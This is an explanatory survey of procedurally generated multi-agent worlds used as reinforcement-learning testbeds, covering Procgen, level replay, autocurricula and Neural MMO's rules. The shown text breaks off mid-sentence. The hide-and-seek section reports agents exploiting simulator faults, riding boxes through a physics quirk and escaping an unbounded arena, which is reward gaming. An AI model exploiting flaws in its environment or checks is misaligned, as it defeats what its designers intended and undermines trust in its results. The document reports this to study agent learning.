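# Procedurally generated multi-agent worlds as testbeds for curriculum learning and open-endedness: Neural MMO, Melting Pot, XLand, Procgen and Craftax compared

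## What these simulated worlds are and how they are meant to teach

Procedurally generated multi-agent worlds are computer simulations, much like video games, in which researchers train artificial players. An algorithm generates the map. Food and tools run short, and several learning players usually share the same space, where they may fight, trade or help one another. Researchers use these worlds to study how a learner gets from easy skills to hard ones, and whether a simulation can keep producing new challenges after its players have mastered the old ones.

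Much of this work uses a few platforms. Procgen is a set of single-player arcade-style games, useful for studying the effect of generated levels without other players. Neural MMO puts more than a hundred players on one map to forage and fight. Melting Pot tests how players cope with partners they have never met. XLand generates three-dimensional worlds and the games played in them. Craftax is a survival game about gathering materials and crafting tools, originally for one player, with later versions for several.

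### Learning by trial and error

An *agent* is an artificial player. At each step it receives an observation, such as the tiles around it, and picks an action. Its *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns observations into actions. *Reinforcement learning* improves the policy by trial and error. The game gives the agent a number, the *reward*, when something good or bad happens, and training shifts the policy towards actions that led to more reward. An *episode* is one full run of the game, and the *return* is the total reward over an episode.

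Most training discounts late rewards. Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, gives the usual form, in which each step of delay multiplies a reward by a factor γ between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward ten steps away keeps about 90% of its value, and one a thousand steps away keeps about 0.004%. So an agent that must cut wood, make a pickaxe and find iron before it earns any reward has almost no signal to learn from at the start, and random actions will rarely complete the sequence. This is a large part of why people teach agents in stages.

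The standard training algorithm is Proximal Policy Optimization, or PPO, which Schulman and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. The agent plays for a while with its current policy. For each action it took, PPO estimates the advantage A, meaning how much better things went than the policy's average from that position, and then makes the good actions more likely and the bad ones less so. The danger is that one big step, on the evidence of one batch of play, can wreck a policy that worked. PPO therefore takes the ratio r of the action's new probability to its old one and maximises, on average over the batch,

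min( r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

where "clip" holds r inside the given range. With ε = 0.2, an action that had a probability of 0.10 and turned out well earns no further credit once its probability passes 0.12. PPO works much the same whatever the agent is practising on. Sullivan, Pégoud and colleagues (2024), in *Syllabus*, which presents a software library for teaching methods, point out that the choice of learning algorithm is largely independent of the choice of what to practise, so most researchers keep PPO and vary the rest.

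An agent learning a multiplayer game needs opponents. The simplest way to provide them is *self-play*, in which the agent plays against copies of itself, so its opponents are always about as good as it is. However, the agent can forget how to beat strategies it abandoned long ago and end up cycling through the same strategies. Mixing older copies into the pool of opponents helps.

A high training score is weak evidence of general skill, because an agent that has run the same maze ten thousand times may have memorised the turns. Samvelyan counts this kind of overfitting among the main obstacles in the field. *Held-out evaluation* checks for it by testing the agent on maps, tasks or co-players that it never met in training. A *co-player* is any other agent in the episode, friend or enemy. Co-players matter here as much as maps do, since an agent can memorise its partners' habits as easily as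 a map's layout.

### Choosing what to practise next

*Procedural generation* means using an algorithm and a random seed to make maps, levels or tasks instead of designing them by hand. In a platform game, seed 7 always gives the same ledges and pits, and seed 8 gives different ones. Each generated instance is called a *level*.

*Curriculum learning* means ordering an agent's practice so that it learns more, as when an archery game offers a still target before a moving one. People can do this by hand. Sullivan and colleagues cite GT Sophy, a program that learned to beat professional players at the racing game Gran Turismo by practising on sections of track its developers had chosen. In an *automatic curriculum*, a program, often called the teacher, chooses the next level or task for the agent, called the student.

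Any such program has to beat *domain randomization*, which is training on levels drawn at random. This baseline is sensible and takes little compute, but it ignores what the student can already do, and random levels can be dull. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) illustrate the problem with a maze game in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*. Blocks scattered at random on a grid seldom line up into walls, so the agent learns to cross cluttered rooms and then fails in a proper maze. The opposite approach is to have a teacher design levels that make the agent's score as low as possible, but the teacher then walls off the goal, and the agent learns nothing from a maze that has no solution.

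Their alternative is *unsupervised environment design*. The designer leaves some features of the game open, such as where the blocks go, and a teacher fills them in to suit the current student, for instance by building longer corridors as the student gets better at short ones. The quantity that Dennis and colleagues have the teacher maximise is *regret*:

regret = best possible return on the level − the agent's return on that level

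An agent's regret on a level is the gap between the best possible score and its own. If the best player could collect ten coins and the agent collects three, its regret is seven. Regret is zero on a maze with no way to the goal, because no player can score, and on a level the agent has mastered, because its score is already the best possible. Regret is high on levels that can be solved but that the agent cannot solve yet.

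Nobody knows the best possible return, so regret has to be estimated. Dennis and colleagues train a second agent on the same levels and use its lead over the student as the estimate. In their tests, students taught this way did better on unfamiliar mazes than students trained on random levels or on the hardest levels the teacher could make. Later methods such as Prioritized Level Replay, which saves promising random levels for repeated practice, estimate regret from the student's own results. Samvelyan warns that all these estimates can mislead. An agent that fails through bad luck can look like one that still has something to learn, so the teacher keeps sending it back to a level where it can learn nothing more.

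### Opponents as a curriculum

Practice can also get harder without a program having to choose anything. *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) introduces this idea with a solitary game of Go, in which one player puts black stones on a 19 × 19 board to surround as much territory as possible. Once the player discovers that the answer is to line the edge, there is nothing more to learn. Adding a second player who puts down white stones turns this into ordinary Go, which has occupied people for millennia.

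Leibo and colleagues call the result an *autocurriculum*, a sequence of rising challenges that learners create for one another as each adapts to the rest. They see it as a possible solution to the "problem problem", which is that researchers have to keep building new environments by hand and cannot build them fast enough. Samvelyan and some others also use the word for levels that a program picks. The distinction matters because the two fail in different ways. A program can pick levels that don't suit the learner, while rivals can keep cycling through the same strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees a continuing supply of new challenges.

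*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI, 2019) describes the best-known demonstration, a game of hide-and-seek. Hiders and seekers move around a simulated physical space with randomly placed walls, rooms, boxes and ramps, and they can grab objects and lock them in place. The hiders get a head start while the seekers cannot move. After that, the hiders receive +1 if all of them are out of the seekers' sight and −1 otherwise, and the seekers receive the reverse. Agents get no reward for touching a box. They trained with PPO and self-play.

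At first the seekers chased and the hiders ran. After roughly 25 million episodes, the hiders were dragging boxes together and locking them into shelters. About 75 million episodes later, the seekers were pushing ramps against the shelters and climbing in. After only about 10 million more, the hiders began dragging the ramps away and locking them before the seekers could move. No new strategy appeared until around 380 million episodes, when the seekers found that they could climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter, because the simulator let an agent push itself along while standing on a box it was holding. The hiders responded by locking every box before they built anything.

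Box-riding was not the only behaviour that OpenAI had not planned for. In early versions the play area had no edge, and according to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), the hiders won every game by taking hold of a wall and running backwards behind it for ever. The final version penalises agents that stray too far. Other learners will also exploit extreme situations in their worlds, including some that the builders never knew about, and some of the resulting behaviour reflects a fault in the simulator more than a skill.

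Reaching the fourth strategy, in which hiders lock the ramps away, took 31.7 billion frames of simulated experience and 34 hours of large-scale training. According to OpenAI's summary, runs that updated the policy on smaller batches, of 8,000 or 16,000, did not reach it within their allotted episodes. When Baker and colleagues reduced the variation between maps, they found that randomisation mattered too.

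To test whether competition caused the learning, OpenAI compared the hide-and-seek players with agents in the same world that had no game to win and earned reward for reaching situations they had rarely seen before. Those agents moved objects around to no obvious purpose, while the hide-and-seek players built shelters. This is decent evidence that competition mattered, though it relies on people watching and judging the behaviour. The evidence that the players' skills transferred to other tasks was weaker. When OpenAI gave them new tasks involving the same kinds of objects, they beat the comparison agents on many of them, but not by much and without learning drastically faster. Agents that could place a box precisely in the game could not readily use that ability outside it.

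*AgentGarten* (2026), a report from the lab MirroS, repeats the hide-and-seek experiment with agents built on pretrained foundation models, which had already learned something about ramps and walls. After each round, the agents wrote down what had worked in a "playbook" for the next round's agents. They built shelters and used ramps within a handful of games, compared with millions in 2019. Most of the original autocurriculum therefore taught basics that agents can skip if they start with human knowledge. It is less clear that such agents would discover something like box-riding, which no human text would have suggested.

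### Worlds with many goals and processes that never stop

Baker and colleagues acknowledge that hide-and-seek has a limited space of strategies. People use the word *open-endedness* loosely, but Stanley, Lehman and Soros (2017), in *Open-endedness*, use it to mean a single process that keeps inventing things of growing complexity more or less forever. Their main example is evolution on Earth, which they describe as one run of one algorithm that produced all of nature. Since the 1990s, programmers have tried to get the same effect in artificial worlds of digital creatures. One of these worlds, Geb, passed the highest grade of a statistical test for open-endedness, but Stanley and colleagues note that observers could see little beyond creatures learning to chase each other. They take this as a reason to distrust the test, and they think open-endedness comes in degrees.

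Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, give a sharper definition. Take a system that produces a sequence of things (levels, say, or successive versions of an agent) and an observer who tries to predict them. Write ℓ(t, T) for the observer's error in predicting item T after studying the first t items. The system is open-ended for that observer if two conditions hold on average:

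- *Novelty*: for any t and any later T, there is a still later T′ with ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T). If the observer stops studying, something harder to predict always comes along.
- *Learnability*: for any t < t′ < T, ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T). More study always makes what comes next easier to predict.

A television showing random static fails on novelty because the observer soon learns that it is only static. One that keeps jumping to unrelated channels can continue to surprise the observer, but it fails on learnability because earlier channels don't help predict the next one. The definition depends on who is watching and for how long, so Hughes and colleagues also allow for systems that are open-ended only up to some time horizon. Hide-and-seek seems to fit that description, because each new strategy surprised human observers but made sense afterwards, until no new strategies appeared.

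A world can allow a huge number of goals without having a process that keeps producing new challenges. The second version of XLand has about 25 billion possible tasks, and a program picks among them to suit the agent. Even so, Hughes and colleagues estimate that novelty began to level off after about a month of training, because the richness of the task space and the size of the agent's network were both limited. They expect the same of POET, a system that evolves obstacle courses alongside the walkers that cross them, once a walker can handle every terrain the generator can produce. Open-endedness depends on whether later levels still teach the agent something, so a large number of levels is weak evidence of it.

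### Why terrain, scarcity, combat and trade might teach

Certain ingredients recur in these worlds, and there is a reason to expect each of them to help agents learn. These reasons are hypotheses, and it is fairly easy to see how each could be false.

Generated terrain should keep agents from memorising a map. If the map keeps changing, a remembered route is useless, and whatever the agent learns should work on maps it has not seen. But if the generated levels differ only superficially, an agent may learn little more from a thousand of them than from ten.

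Scarcity should put pressure on players without anyone having to design it, though it could just as easily starve beginners before they learn to eat. In the first Neural MMO, as OpenAI described it, forest tiles hold a limited amount of food that grows back slowly, so players compete for food and have a reason to walk further when others have emptied the nearest tiles. Leibo and colleagues point to a training method in which successful groups grow in number, which leaves more players competing for the same supply.

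Combat introduces the hide-and-seek mechanism, with the same risk of cycles. Cooperation may also produce a sequence of challenges. If a group prevents overfishing by punishing members who do it, the punishers are worse off for doing so, and each member would rather leave the punishing to others. Leibo and colleagues suggest that solving one such problem tends to create another.

Prerequisites put skills in order. An agent that needs a wooden pickaxe to mine stone will learn to make the pickaxe before it learns to mine stone, and the designer can give a small reward for each step. The sequence is finite, though, and without the small rewards, discounting makes such a long chain of steps hard to learn.

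Trade should reward specialists. If one player fishes well and another makes good tools, both gain by exchanging, so a population could develop several skills where a lone learner would settle on one. Specialisation is hard to start, though, because it brings no benefit until there is someone to trade with.

### Three questions for every platform

The platforms differ so much that a score on one means nothing on another. Three questions still allow a comparison.

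1. What varies from one episode to the next: the map, the task, the co-players, or some mixture of them?
2. Who supplies the difficulty: the designer, a program that picks levels or tasks, or other learners?
3. What do the researchers hold out at test time?

In hide-and-seek, the map and objects varied and the opponents kept learning, but the task and the physics stayed fixed. The difficulty came from the other learners. In many worlds, it comes from several sources at once. If an agent improves in a world with generated maps, rivals and a progression of tools, the improvement alone doesn't show which of them caused it. Only an experiment that removes one and keeps the others can show that.

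How much a result shows depends on the answer to the third question. OpenAI held out a set of new tasks with familiar objects, and the agents' modest results on them are better evidence of what they had learned than the shelters are. Holding out only new maps tests whether an agent memorised the terrain, but not how it would fare with unfamiliar agents.

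## Procgen: generated levels for a single player

Procgen is a set of 16 arcade-style games in which an algorithm builds every level from a seed. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced it to test whether agents learn skills that work on new levels or just memorise the levels they train on. In CoinRun, the player runs to the right, past saws, enemies and chasms, to reach a coin. In Maze, a mouse looks for cheese in mazes that range from 3 × 3 to 25 × 25. The generator also varies the artwork and backgrounds, so an agent can't rely on a key always looking the same. In every game the agent sees a 64 × 64 pixel image and chooses among 15 actions.

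Procgen has only one learning agent, scripted enemies and no trade. Neither the world nor anything the player collects carries over to the next episode. This makes it an unusual comparison for Neural MMO or Melting Pot, but a good control case, because a researcher can change the supply of levels and keep everything else the same. The games run fast enough to make such experiments practical.

Each game has an easy and a hard mode, which set the range of levels the generator produces, but levels within a mode still differ a lot in difficulty. Cobbe and colleagues believe that more than 99% of levels are solvable. The games are deterministic, so the same seed and the same actions always lead to the same result, and an agent can get through a level by memorising a sequence of actions.

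### How many levels an agent needs

The standard test trains an agent on levels from one set of seeds and evaluates it on levels from others. The *generalisation gap* is the difference between the training and test scores. Cobbe and colleagues recommend training on 500 levels for 200 million steps in hard mode, or on 200 levels for 25 million steps in easy mode. Researchers still use this recipe. For example, *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) trains on seeds 0 to 199 and tests on an endless stream of levels starting at seed 200.

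Cobbe and colleagues trained PPO agents for 200 million steps each on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels, to see how the gap between training and test performance depends on the number of levels. Agents overfitted strongly to the small sets in almost every game. The gap shrank as the sets grew, but closing it took as many as 10,000 levels. With the recommended 500 levels, agents still overfit a lot in most games, and in some of the others the gap is small only because the agent plays badly on both training and test levels.

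Cobbe and colleagues also trained agents on one fixed sequence of levels, as in most video games, and the agents became competent on the first several. Shuffling the order at test time showed that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

In many games, adding levels also raised the *training* score once the set was large enough. This is surprising because a larger set is harder to memorise, and in ordinary supervised learning the training score usually falls. Cobbe and colleagues attribute the rise to an implicit curriculum, in which what the agent learns on the easy levels in a large random set helps it with harder ones. A second experiment fits this explanation. They picked one hard level by hand in each of eight games and trained PPO on that level alone. After 200 million steps the average return was zero in all eight games, because the agent never found a reward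 to learn from. Variety therefore seems to help agents learn as well as stopping them from memorising, though neither experiment traced which levels helped.

A competition at the 2020 NeurIPS machine-learning conference shows how much else affects the gap. According to Mohanty, Kolobov and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks*, 545 people registered. Entrants had 8 million training steps per game, and the final round covered the 16 public games plus four that the organisers had kept hidden. To average across games, the organisers used the normalised return from the Procgen paper:

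normalised return = (R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min)

R is the agent's return, R_min is roughly what an agent scores without seeing the screen, and R_max is roughly the best possible return. The organisers' standard PPO agent scored 0.370 with unlimited training levels and 0.200 with only 200 levels. The winning team, TRI, scored 0.768 and 0.608. It used Phasic Policy Gradient, an algorithm related to PPO, and randomly shifted the images during training.

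MSRL, the runner-up with 200 levels, used plain PPO with a penalty on large network weights and carefully tuned settings. It scored 0.529, higher than the standard agent scored with unlimited levels. Poor tuning can therefore account for much of what looks like a shortage of levels, and a new curriculum's gains mean little unless it beats a well-tuned baseline.

### Prioritized Level Replay, step by step

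Even with a fixed set of levels, a teacher can decide which one the agent plays next. *Prioritized Level Replay* (Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2020) proposed a rule for this that needs no knowledge of the game, only the ability to reload a level by its seed.

Before each episode, the program either picks a new level or replays an old one. On Procgen, the chance of a replay equals the share of the training set that the agent has already seen, so it is 25% after 50 of 200 levels and 100% once the agent has seen them all. The program needs a score for each old level to choose which one to replay.

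The score comes from the agent's own predictions. Alongside its policy, a PPO agent learns a value estimate V, which predicts how much discounted reward is still to come from the current position. At each step k the prediction error is

δ_k = r_k + γV(next position) − V(current position)

where r_k is the reward at that step. The level's score after an episode of length T is

S = (1/T) × Σ_t | Σ_{k ≥ t} (γλ)^(k−t) δ_k |

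The inner sum adds up the errors from step t onwards, and λ, a number between 0 and 1, controls how quickly the weight on later errors shrinks. The outer sum averages the absolute value of the result over the episode, so the score is the average size of the agent's value errors. Taking absolute values stops positive and negative errors from cancelling. If the agent's predictions are off by +2, −2 and +1, the score is 1.67, whereas the plain average would be 0.33.

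Jiang and colleagues argue that this error is largest on levels at the edge of the agent's ability. The agent correctly expects to succeed on levels it has mastered and to fail on levels far too hard for it. On levels in between, its results vary, so its predictions are often wrong. The researchers' argument is about games with rare rewards. Samvelyan's warning about such estimates applies where luck decides much of the score.

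The program then ranks the levels from the highest score to the lowest and gives each a probability:

P_S(i) = (1/rank_i)^(1/β) / Σ_j (1/rank_j)^(1/β)

A small β concentrates practice on the highest-ranked levels. Because practice depends on rank, the top level gets the same share however far its score exceeds the others.

Scores go out of date, however. If the agent last played a level a thousand episodes ago, its score describes a much weaker player. So the program computes a second probability from staleness, where c is the number of episodes so far and C_i is the episode in which the agent last played level i:

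P_C(i) = (c − C_i) / Σ_j (c − C_j)

The final probability mixes the two, with ρ as the share that goes to staleness:

P(i) = (1 − ρ) × P_S(i) + ρ × P_C(i)

Suppose three levels rank first, second and third, and β is 0.5, so that each level's weight is 1/rank². The weights are 1, 1/4 and 1/9. Dividing by their sum gives probabilities of about 0.73, 0.18 and 0.08. Now let the agent have last played the three levels 1, 3 and 6 episodes ago, which makes their staleness shares 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. With ρ = 0.1, the final probabilities are:

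- first level: 0.9 × 0.735 + 0.1 × 0.1 ≈ 0.67
- second level: 0.9 × 0.184 + 0.1 × 0.3 ≈ 0.20
- third level: 0.9 × 0.082 + 0.1 × 0.6 ≈ 0.13

The third level's chance rises from 8% to 13%, and keeps rising for as long as the agent doesn't play it.

The setting that worked best on Procgen was much greedier. With β = 0.1, the weight is 1/rank¹⁰, so the second-ranked level gets about a thousandth the weight of the first. Nearly all score-based replays go to the top-ranked level until a new episode there changes its score. Staleness offsets this concentration on one level. When Jiang and colleagues used scores alone, or staleness alone, agents did considerably worse than with random sampling.

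### What replay gained, game by game

Jiang and colleagues compared PPO trained on randomly drawn levels with PPO trained on replayed levels. The figures below are average scores on unseen levels, over ten training runs in easy mode and five in hard mode. They come from the paper that introduced the replay method and now serve as a baseline.

| Game | What the player does | Easy: random | Easy: replay | Hard: random | Hard: replay |
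|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigFish | eats smaller fish to grow | 3.7 | 10.9 | 9.7 | 15.3 |
| BossFight | shoots down a large starship | 7.7 | 8.9 | 9.6 | 9.7 |
| CaveFlyer | flies through caves to a goal | 5.4 | 6.3 | 3.5 | 6.4 |
| Chaser | collects orbs in a maze, as in Pac-Man | 5.2 | 6.9 | 5.9 | 6.8 |
| Climber | climbs platforms for stars | 5.9 | 6.3 | 5.3 | 7.4 |
| CoinRun | runs to a coin past obstacles | 8.6 | 8.8 | 4.5 | 6.8 |
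| Dodgeball | throws balls at enemies | 1.7 | 1.8 | 3.9 | 7.4 |
| FruitBot | collects fruit, avoids other objects | 27.3 | 28.0 | 11.9 | 16.7 |
| Heist | finds keys to reach a gem | 2.8 | 2.9 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Jumper | jumps through an open map to a carrot | 5.7 | 5.8 | 3.2 | 3.5 |
| Leaper | crosses roads and rivers, as in Frogger | 4.2 | 6.8 | 7.1 | 7.4 |
| Maze | finds cheese in a maze | 5.5 | 5.5 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
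| Miner | digs for diamonds under boulders | 8.7 | 9.6 | 12.8 | 11.3 |
| Ninja | jumps between ledges, avoids bombs | 6.0 | 7.2 | 5.2 | 6.1 |
| Plunder | sinks enemy ships, spares friendly ones | 5.1 | 8.7 | 3.2 | 8.6 |
| StarPilot | shoots and dodges in a scrolling game | 26.8 | 27.9 | 5.5 | 5.4 |

Averaged over games, replay scored 28% more than random sampling in easy mode and 35% more in hard mode. In easy mode, ten of the 16 games showed a statistically significant gain in either final score or speed of learning. BigFish, Plunder and Leaper account for nearly three-quarters of the easy-mode gain, and the median game improved by only about 8%. Replay brought no improvement in Maze, and it made results worse in Miner in hard mode.

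Replay combined with UCB-DrAC, a method that alters the images the agent sees, beat random sampling by 76% in easy mode and 83% in hard mode, far more than either method did alone. The two probably fix different problems, since replay changes which levels the agent practises on and UCB-DrAC changes how they look.

Procgen's levels have no difficulty labels, so we can't use it to test directly whether these gains come from leading the agent from easy levels to hard ones. Jiang and colleagues therefore turned to MiniGrid, a set of grid puzzles whose difficulty they could judge by features such as the number of rooms. There, practice shifted towards harder puzzles as training went on. On the hardest set, replay on 6,000 levels beat random sampling from all of the roughly four billion, although replay didn't seem to find a useful order for about the first 4,000 updates.

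Garcin, Guo and colleagues (2023) offer a different explanation for Procgen itself in *How the level sampling process impacts zero-shot generalisation in deep reinforcement learning*. Every level has its own expected score, so an agent can predict value perfectly only if it recognises which level it is on. A very small value error is therefore a sign that the agent is memorising. Replay sets such levels aside, which reduces the data that encourages memorising. The more accurately a simple classifier could identify the training level from the agent's internal state, the larger the generalisation gap tended to be. Replay also improved test scores much more than training scores.

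If they are right, replay on Procgen mostly prevents memorising, and its role as a curriculum is secondary. But preventing memorising is not enough by itself. When Garcin and colleagues picked levels purely to make them hard to recognise, the gap shrank the most, but the agents learned the games so much worse that the smaller gap did not make up for it.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Researchers still build on level replay. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026), for example, uses the same formula to choose which levels to repeat. The largest recent gains on Procgen itself have come from changing the learner.

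Liu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics*, start from the same fact as Garcin and colleagues, that levels differ in expected score. Two levels may look alike at some moment even though the agent usually scores 8 on one and 2 on the other. A single value estimate that can't tell them apart settles at about 5. PPO then reinforces play that scores 7 on the easy level, which is below average there, and discourages play that scores 4 on the hard level, which is above average. They tell the value estimator, but not the policy, which level the agent is playing, so the policy needs no level number at test time.

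For each of the 16 games, Liu and colleagues trained agents on 200 levels for 25 million steps and tested them on 600 unseen levels. The agent with a separate value output for each level scored 40.8% higher than their ordinary PPO agent. It did better in 14 games, scoring 9.0 compared with 4.4 in BossFight and 13.1 compared with 8.0 in StarPilot. In *Understanding and Improving Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Klein, Lang and colleagues (2025) report a 52% gain in test score, but over earlier hyperbolic agents, whose networks represent situations in a curved space that suits branching choices.

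These percentages cannot fairly be ranked against each other or against the replay results, because the baselines differ so much. On Heist, the ordinary agent scored 0.24 in Liu and colleagues' experiments and 2.8 in Jiang and colleagues'.

Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, found one likely reason. At test time an agent can either draw an action at random from its policy's probabilities or always take the most probable one. Keshari tested the same trained agents both ways, after 8 million steps, and compared them with an agent that acted at random. On unseen Miner levels, drawing actions from the policy scored 5.93, random play scored 1.17, and always taking the top action scored 0.60. A competent agent can therefore look worse than chance when it always takes the top action, perhaps because it repeats the same mistake forever. One team in the 2020 competition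 had noticed its agent getting stuck in this way. In FruitBot, however, always taking the top action did better. Keshari also examined the code behind twelve Procgen projects and found that nine draw actions from the policy's probabilities without setting this explicitly.

The random player's scores also help in interpreting older results. Keshari's trained agents scored 2.88 on unseen Heist levels, no better than random play at 3.15. After 25 million steps, their score on training levels had reached 6.94, but their score on unseen levels had not changed. Jiang and colleagues' agents scored 2.8 and 2.9 on Heist, both below the 3.5 that Cobbe and colleagues give as trivially achievable in easy mode. We therefore can't tell from the Heist row whether replay is a good curriculum, since neither agent had learned to play new levels. *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (2025) describes Maze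 and Heist as the hardest Procgen games for generalisation, where for years methods barely improved on a random walk.

### Why seeds make a limited curriculum

Liu and colleagues could use level numbers because a value estimator only needs to tell levels apart. A teacher also needs information about how levels compare, but a higher seed doesn't mean a harder level, and levels with consecutive seeds may have nothing in common. A curriculum over seeds can replay levels the agent has already met. It can also draw new levels and keep those with high scores, as Jiang and colleagues did in an extension for unlimited levels. But it can't request a level slightly harder than the last. If only one level in a thousand contains what the agent needs to practise, the program has to try about a thousand levels to find it.

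Tan, Wang and Wang (2023) point out in *C-Procgen* that an obvious curriculum for the game Leaper would start with a few lanes of traffic and add more, but Procgen has no setting for the number of lanes. A researcher can choose only easy or hard mode, and has to do so before training starts. Tan and colleagues also show that some easy-mode levels are harder than some hard-mode ones. Their modified version of Procgen has more than 200 settings across the 16 games, including the number of sections in a level and the player's speed, and a program can change them between episodes. They measured its computational overhead but trained no agents, so the paper has no evidence that the settings help. They also warn that so many settings will make results harder to compare.

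*Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Chen, 2026) presents PATH, a teaching method that places levels on a map of prerequisites and moves the agent on only when it has mastered the current level. PATH outperformed level replay on MiniGrid and on a walking task, where a program can make a level harder by adding an obstacle or increasing a parameter. Without such controls, someone has to infer the order from features of the levels, such as the number of lanes in Leaper.

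How much this matters depends on the game. Replay did well on BigFish and Plunder without any information about difficulty, presumably because random levels already covered a useful range. Sullivan and colleagues later found that curricula over seeds had little effect in more complex games.

Even with better controls, Procgen would have a ceiling. Cobbe and colleagues trained PPO for 8 billion steps to find the top scores for StarPilot and FruitBot, and the resulting agents played almost perfectly. The enemies in those games never adapt, so these agents have almost nothing left to learn from new levels, however many are generated.

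## Neural MMO: foraging, combat and trade in a shared world

Neural MMO borrows its design from massively multiplayer online games, in which thousands of people share one persistent world. Joseph Suarez started it as a side project in 2017 and wrote the first public version during an internship at OpenAI. In the standard setting, 128 agents share one map, and all of them need food and water and can attack. The same area of the map can become harder to survive in as the other agents improve, whereas an agent learns nothing more from a Procgen level once it has mastered it.

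The map and the co-players vary, but until 2023 the basic goal was always to stay alive. The rules have changed a lot, so a result from 2019 comes from a much simpler world than the current one. The Neural MMO project's version history lists the rules in the order they were added.

| Rule | How it ties one agent's choices to the others' | Added in |
|---|---|---|
| Food that runs out and regrows | One agent's meal leaves less for everyone nearby | v1.0 (2019) |
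| Endless water, but only in some places | Thirsty agents have to gather at the same shores | v1.0 (2019) |
| Attacks that steal food and water | A neighbour is a danger and also a possible meal | v1.0 (2019) |
| Skill levels that rise with use | What an agent has practised decides whom it can safely fight | v1.2 (by 2020) |
| Computer-controlled characters and armour | Agents who win armour become more dangerous to the rest | v1.5 (2021) |
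| Combat styles that beat one another in a cycle | The best style depends on what the others have trained | v1.6 (2022) |
| Gathering professions, tools and a global market | An agent can sell what others lack and buy what it cannot make | v1.6 (2022) |
| Assigned tasks | Agents with different goals want the same resources | v2.0 (2023) |

Version 2.0 is a rewrite of the code. Suárez, Isola and colleagues (2023) acknowledge in *Neural MMO 2.0* that it adds no game mechanics to those in version 1.

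### Terrain made from noise

*Neural MMO* (Suarez, Du and colleagues, 2019) generates its maps with Perlin noise, an algorithm that gives each tile a number that changes smoothly from one tile to the next. The generator combines coarse and fine layers of this noise, then assigns a material, such as water, grass, forest or stone, to each range of numbers. Because neighbouring tiles have similar numbers, the materials form lakes, woods and ridges, unlike the scattered blocks in the random mazes that Dennis and colleagues criticised. Agents can walk on grass and forest but not on stone, and lava kills them. Each agent sees only the 15 × 15 square of tiles around it.

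Later generators vary the terrain more. According to Neural MMO's *game wiki*, the current generator uses one noise pattern to stretch another and makes features finer near the edges of the map than in the middle. This is barely visible on the standard 128 × 128 tile map.

Designers can also make difficulty vary across a map. *Neural MMO v1.3* (Suarez, Du and colleagues, 2020) describes a map where agents start in a small safe area with little or no food. As an agent walks outwards, it finds more food and rougher ground, and increasingly powerful agents can attack it. It can therefore choose how much difficulty to face by how far it goes. Suarez and colleagues trained their agents on a different map, so they have no evidence that this design works as a curriculum. In version 2.0, the map gets harder towards the centre instead. Teams start around the edge, computer-controlled characters are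 stronger and more aggressive further in, and a fog closes in and forces the survivors together.

### How many agents a wood can feed

In the 2019 world, an agent starts with 32 food, 32 water and 10 health. It loses one food and one water each *tick*, the world's unit of time. Stepping onto a forest tile gives it 5 food and strips the tile bare. Stepping next to water gives it 5 water, and the water never runs out. An agent loses one health per tick when it has no food and another when it has no water, so an agent that stands still dies after about 37 ticks.

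A bare tile has a 2.5% chance of regrowing on each tick, so the average wait is 1/0.025 = 40 ticks. Half the tiles regrow within 28 ticks, but about 8% are still bare after 100.

If agents ate every tile the moment it regrew, each tile would yield 5 food every 40 ticks, or one-eighth of a unit per tick. An agent uses one unit per tick, so

agents fed ≤ forest tiles × 0.025 × 5 = forest tiles / 8

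A wood of 80 tiles can feed ten agents at most, and in practice fewer, because agents can't be everywhere at once. If an agent walks a loop that crosses each of its tiles once every 40 ticks, the chance that a given tile has regrown between visits is 1 − 0.975⁴⁰, or about 64%. Each tile then yields about 3.2 food per lap on average, so the agent needs 13 tiles instead of eight. If a second agent joins the loop, it will eat some of the tiles before the first gets back to them, and the first will have to walk further or go hungry even though the second hasn't attacked it. Both also need a drink every five ticks on average, so a wood far from water is less useful.

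The 2019 supplement shows maps of 80 × 80 tiles, on which 16 long-lived agents need at least 128 forest tiles (2% of the map) and 128 agents need at least 1,024 (16%). The number of agents is therefore likely to matter, because a large group has to spread out while a small one can live off the nearest forest. These estimates are too high where agents die young, because each new agent starts with 32 food, more than six tiles' worth.

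The numbers differ in version 2.0, where agents start with 100 food and lose 5 per tick, so a full supply lasts 20 ticks. One tile of foliage refills their food completely. Agents recover health while their food and water are both above half.

### What a fight is worth

The 2019 agents had three attacks. Melee reached only adjacent tiles but did 10 damage, enough to kill in one hit because agents had 10 health. A ranged attack did 2 damage at up to two tiles. A mage attack did 1 damage at up to three tiles and froze its target for two ticks, long enough for the attacker to run away or close in. Every point of damage moved one food and one water from the victim to the attacker, so a melee kill could yield as much food as two forest tiles. Newcomers were immune for their first 15 ticks, which stopped other agents from waiting at the entrance to kill them.

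Suarez and colleagues made melee too strong on purpose, to check whether agents would notice. The agents learned to use it and to keep their distance, since whoever struck first won. The check worked, but a world with one best weapon leaves agents little to learn about choosing weapons.

Version 1.6 replaced this with a cycle in which melee beats ranged, ranged beats mage and mage beats melee. An agent's weakness depends on the style it has trained most. If most agents train melee, then mage attacks pay best, and once enough agents have switched to mage, ranged attacks do. Agents have a reason to pay attention to what the others are doing. However, the same rule could also keep a population going round in circles without anyone getting better. The damage is

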